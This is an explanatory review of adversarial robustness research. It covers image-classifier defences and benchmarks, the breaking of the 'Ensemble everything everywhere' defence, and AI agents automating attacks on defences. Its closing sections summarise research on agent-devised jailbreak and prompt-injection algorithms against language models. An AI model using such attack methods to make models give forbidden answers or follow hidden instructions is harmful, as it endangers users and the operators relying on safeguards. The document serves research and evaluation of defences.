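### Ensembles with different weaknesses

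DVERGE (2020) and TRS (2021) combine several networks and train them to have different weaknesses, so a perturbation that fools one may fail on the others. TRS does this by making the networks' losses smooth and their gradients dissimilar.

A linear approximation shows how much dissimilar gradients can help. Suppose k networks have perpendicular gradients of equal size, and an attacker wants to raise all their losses equally with a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length. The perturbation then has only 1/√k of the effect on each network that it could have if it targeted that network alone. With three networks, that is about 58%, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.7 times as long to get the same effect, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

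In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the TRS and DVERGE ensembles both did worse under attack on CIFAR-10 than a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, TRS gained 6.3 points under attack but lost 4.9 on clean images, while DVERGE, which was designed for CIFAR-10 and is difficult to train on other datasets, hardly learned the task. The researchers lacked the computing resources to train either ensemble on ImageNet. These results suggest that dissimilar gradients have so far added little to adversarial training, although the researchers who reported them had invented a competing defence.

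### A common test for direct attacks

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence, which makes results easier to compare. It includes Square Attack and versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. A model gets credit for an input only if it classifies that input correctly under all four attacks.

RobustBench is a public ranking that applies AutoAttack to published models at fixed budgets, including 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. It excludes some kinds of defence that mainly disable gradients, and it accepts results from adaptive attacks when AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness.

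*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was MeanSparse, from 2024. The table compares it with earlier networks at a budget of 8.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under direct attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | about 2018 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 20-step gradient attack |
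| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 20-step gradient attack |
| Previous record before MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is usually stronger than a 20-step gradient attack, so the improvement since TRADES is probably somewhat larger than the 19 points in the table. Clean accuracy also rose by nearly nine points over the same period, so models did not become more robust by giving up accuracy on ordinary pictures. MeanSparse still fails on about a quarter of pictures when the attacker has its weights, even though the task has only ten classes of small pictures. None of the 98 models in this part of Bunzel's review is newer than 2024.

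Bunzel reports that 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean pictures and 46.7% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4. The ten most robust averaged 77.9% on clean pictures. The feature-denoising network from 2018 kept 42.6% accuracy at a budget of 16, but against an attack that is easier to resist, with randomly chosen target labels, so these figures don't show how much ImageNet models have improved.

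Making models robust still lowers their accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinarily trained network of the same design and found that the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network, though part of that difference comes from the networks' designs.

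### The limits of more compute and data

Recent CIFAR-10 records used larger networks and many more training pictures, most of which came from image generators. To estimate how far this approach could go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted curves to the results. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, one of the curves is

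L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss on test pictures, N the number of weights in the network, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters constants fitted to the data. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms towards zero, but E remains. In terms of accuracy under attack, this limit is about 90%.

The researchers used the curves to allocate their computation more efficiently. With as much computation as the previous record holder required, they trained a network less than a third the size that reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point higher. A larger run, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, set the record of 73.7% that MeanSparse later beat with a network of the same basic design. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest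 graphics processors of the time.

Human accuracy was also well below 100%. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had altered successfully. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because people, and the language model GPT-4, could not reliably recognise the original subject. Some of these had no clear object left, and in 39% of them the network and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class.

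Changes within a budget of 8 can therefore alter the correct label of such small pictures, although the test is scored as if they never did. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. The network is therefore closer to perfect robustness than its original score suggests, but most of its failures are on valid pictures.

The 90% limit is a rough estimate, extrapolated from one type of network and one image dataset to at least a hundred million times the computation of the record run. The close match with human accuracy may be partly luck, since only three people took part and the attack targeted the network, not them. Better training methods could also change the curve. The estimate of the computation needed is stronger evidence that enlarging current networks and datasets will not be enough, because the amount would be impractical even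 if the estimate were several orders of magnitude too high.

### A defence that passed AutoAttack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that did not need adversarial training. The defence copies a CIFAR picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise to the copies, shifts them slightly, changes their contrast and colour, and gives them all to one network at once. To fool the network, a perturbation then has to work at several levels of detail.

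The defence also uses predictions from layers inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack made a network label a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still contained mostly dog-like features. They combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class.
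3. For each class, take the median or another middle-ranking score, and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose three layers give "dog" scores of 2, 3 and 4, and "car" scores of 10, 1 and 2. The average is higher for "car" because of the first layer's extreme score of 10. After the subtractions, the dog scores are −8, 0 and 0, and the car scores are 0, −2 and −2. The median is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so CrossMax outputs "dog".

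Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Perturbations aimed at a class also looked like that class to people, and the researchers took this as further evidence that the model had learned robust features.

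Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then showed that the defence masked gradients. The random changes made the loss so jagged that a single gradient was unreliable, and CrossMax also misdirected the attack. They had first checked the original evaluation by replacing the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of pictures, so it was too weak to establish robustness.

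They trained the version without adversarial training using the published code and attacked 100 test pictures from each collection. In the table, each row after the gradient attack adds a change to the row above it.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
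| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed perturbations on that smoother copy, and used them against the full defence. Like the attacks on the 2017 defences, this one needed only known techniques. Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying such techniques carefully.

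Zhang and colleagues' first attempt, from November 2024, put the defence's accuracy near zero, but it contained a serious error. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack exceeded its budget. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8 from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160. Fort found the error in December 2024, and the researchers acknowledged it within days. The table gives the corrected results. To avoid similar errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the finished pictures and check them with a separate program.

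Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. In preliminary tests, a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the perturbations were correctly limited. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because a test on 100 pictures has a margin of error of about six points. But both sides' results are far below the 48% originally claimed for CIFAR-100.

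Fort also showed a lecture audience two altered pictures that had fooled the model. Given a short list of labels, most people chose the same ones as the model, "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea. This is consistent with the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found, but two examples cannot show how often people agree with a fooled model.

### Can AI agents test defences?

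If breaking a defence mostly requires known techniques, an AI agent might do it without expert help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions from a training course. The agents received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to produce altered copies within a fixed budget. They succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

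The best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51, or about 21%. The researchers had divided the task into four steps, which shows where it got stuck:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Make a successful iterated attack | 11 |

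Much of the difficulty was in the software. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacked. Masked gradients caused other failures, because the agent never found a way round them when following the gradient made no progress. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, but far fewer of the published ones. The agents could evidently carry out standard attacks when the code was easy to work with.

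These models date from early 2025 or before, and the same agents would probably do much better with current ones. In March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The algorithms attacked language models with jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden answers, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that a model reads. In June, *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten prompt-injection defences with an automated attacker that adapts to each one, and found that fixed tests often overestimate the defences. Neither result shows how many of the 51 image defences a current agent could break, but both suggest that automated testing now involves more than running a fixed set of attacks.

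### Are newer problems harder to measure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images. An image attack has a clear budget, and the resulting label is either right or wrong. With a jailbreak, researchers have to decide what counts as harmful, and they often ask another language model to judge. A jailbreak also has no natural budget, because attackers may write any text they like. Results are hard to reproduce because companies can change their models without notice. Rando and colleagues note that even the simpler image problem remains unsolved after a decade, and they fear that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

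Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. Researchers may have moved to harder problems because those are the ones that matter in practice. Blocking a harmful answer might also be easier than labelling every picture correctly, because the answer is unacceptable in any context. Newer language models are often harder to attack than older ones, but Rando and colleagues reply that this mostly shows better resistance to typical attacks, and that a determined attacker can still succeed against most models.

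Tests of multimodal models support their concern about measurement, since the reported success rates depend heavily on the chosen similarity threshold. By contrast, Fort could compare pixel values with the budget to prove that the attack on his defence had broken the rules. A similar mistake would be harder to find in a test with no agreed limit on the attacker.

The newer problems vary in difficulty, though. Researchers can check directly whether a prompt injection made an agent send an email, so automated attacks have a clear goal, but they still have to search a much larger space than image attacks do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that simple algorithms find weaknesses in image defences far more effectively than people can, whereas human experts still routinely beat automated attacks on language models. *Claudini* compared its agents' algorithms with other algorithms, so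 its results do not show that automation has caught up with those experts.
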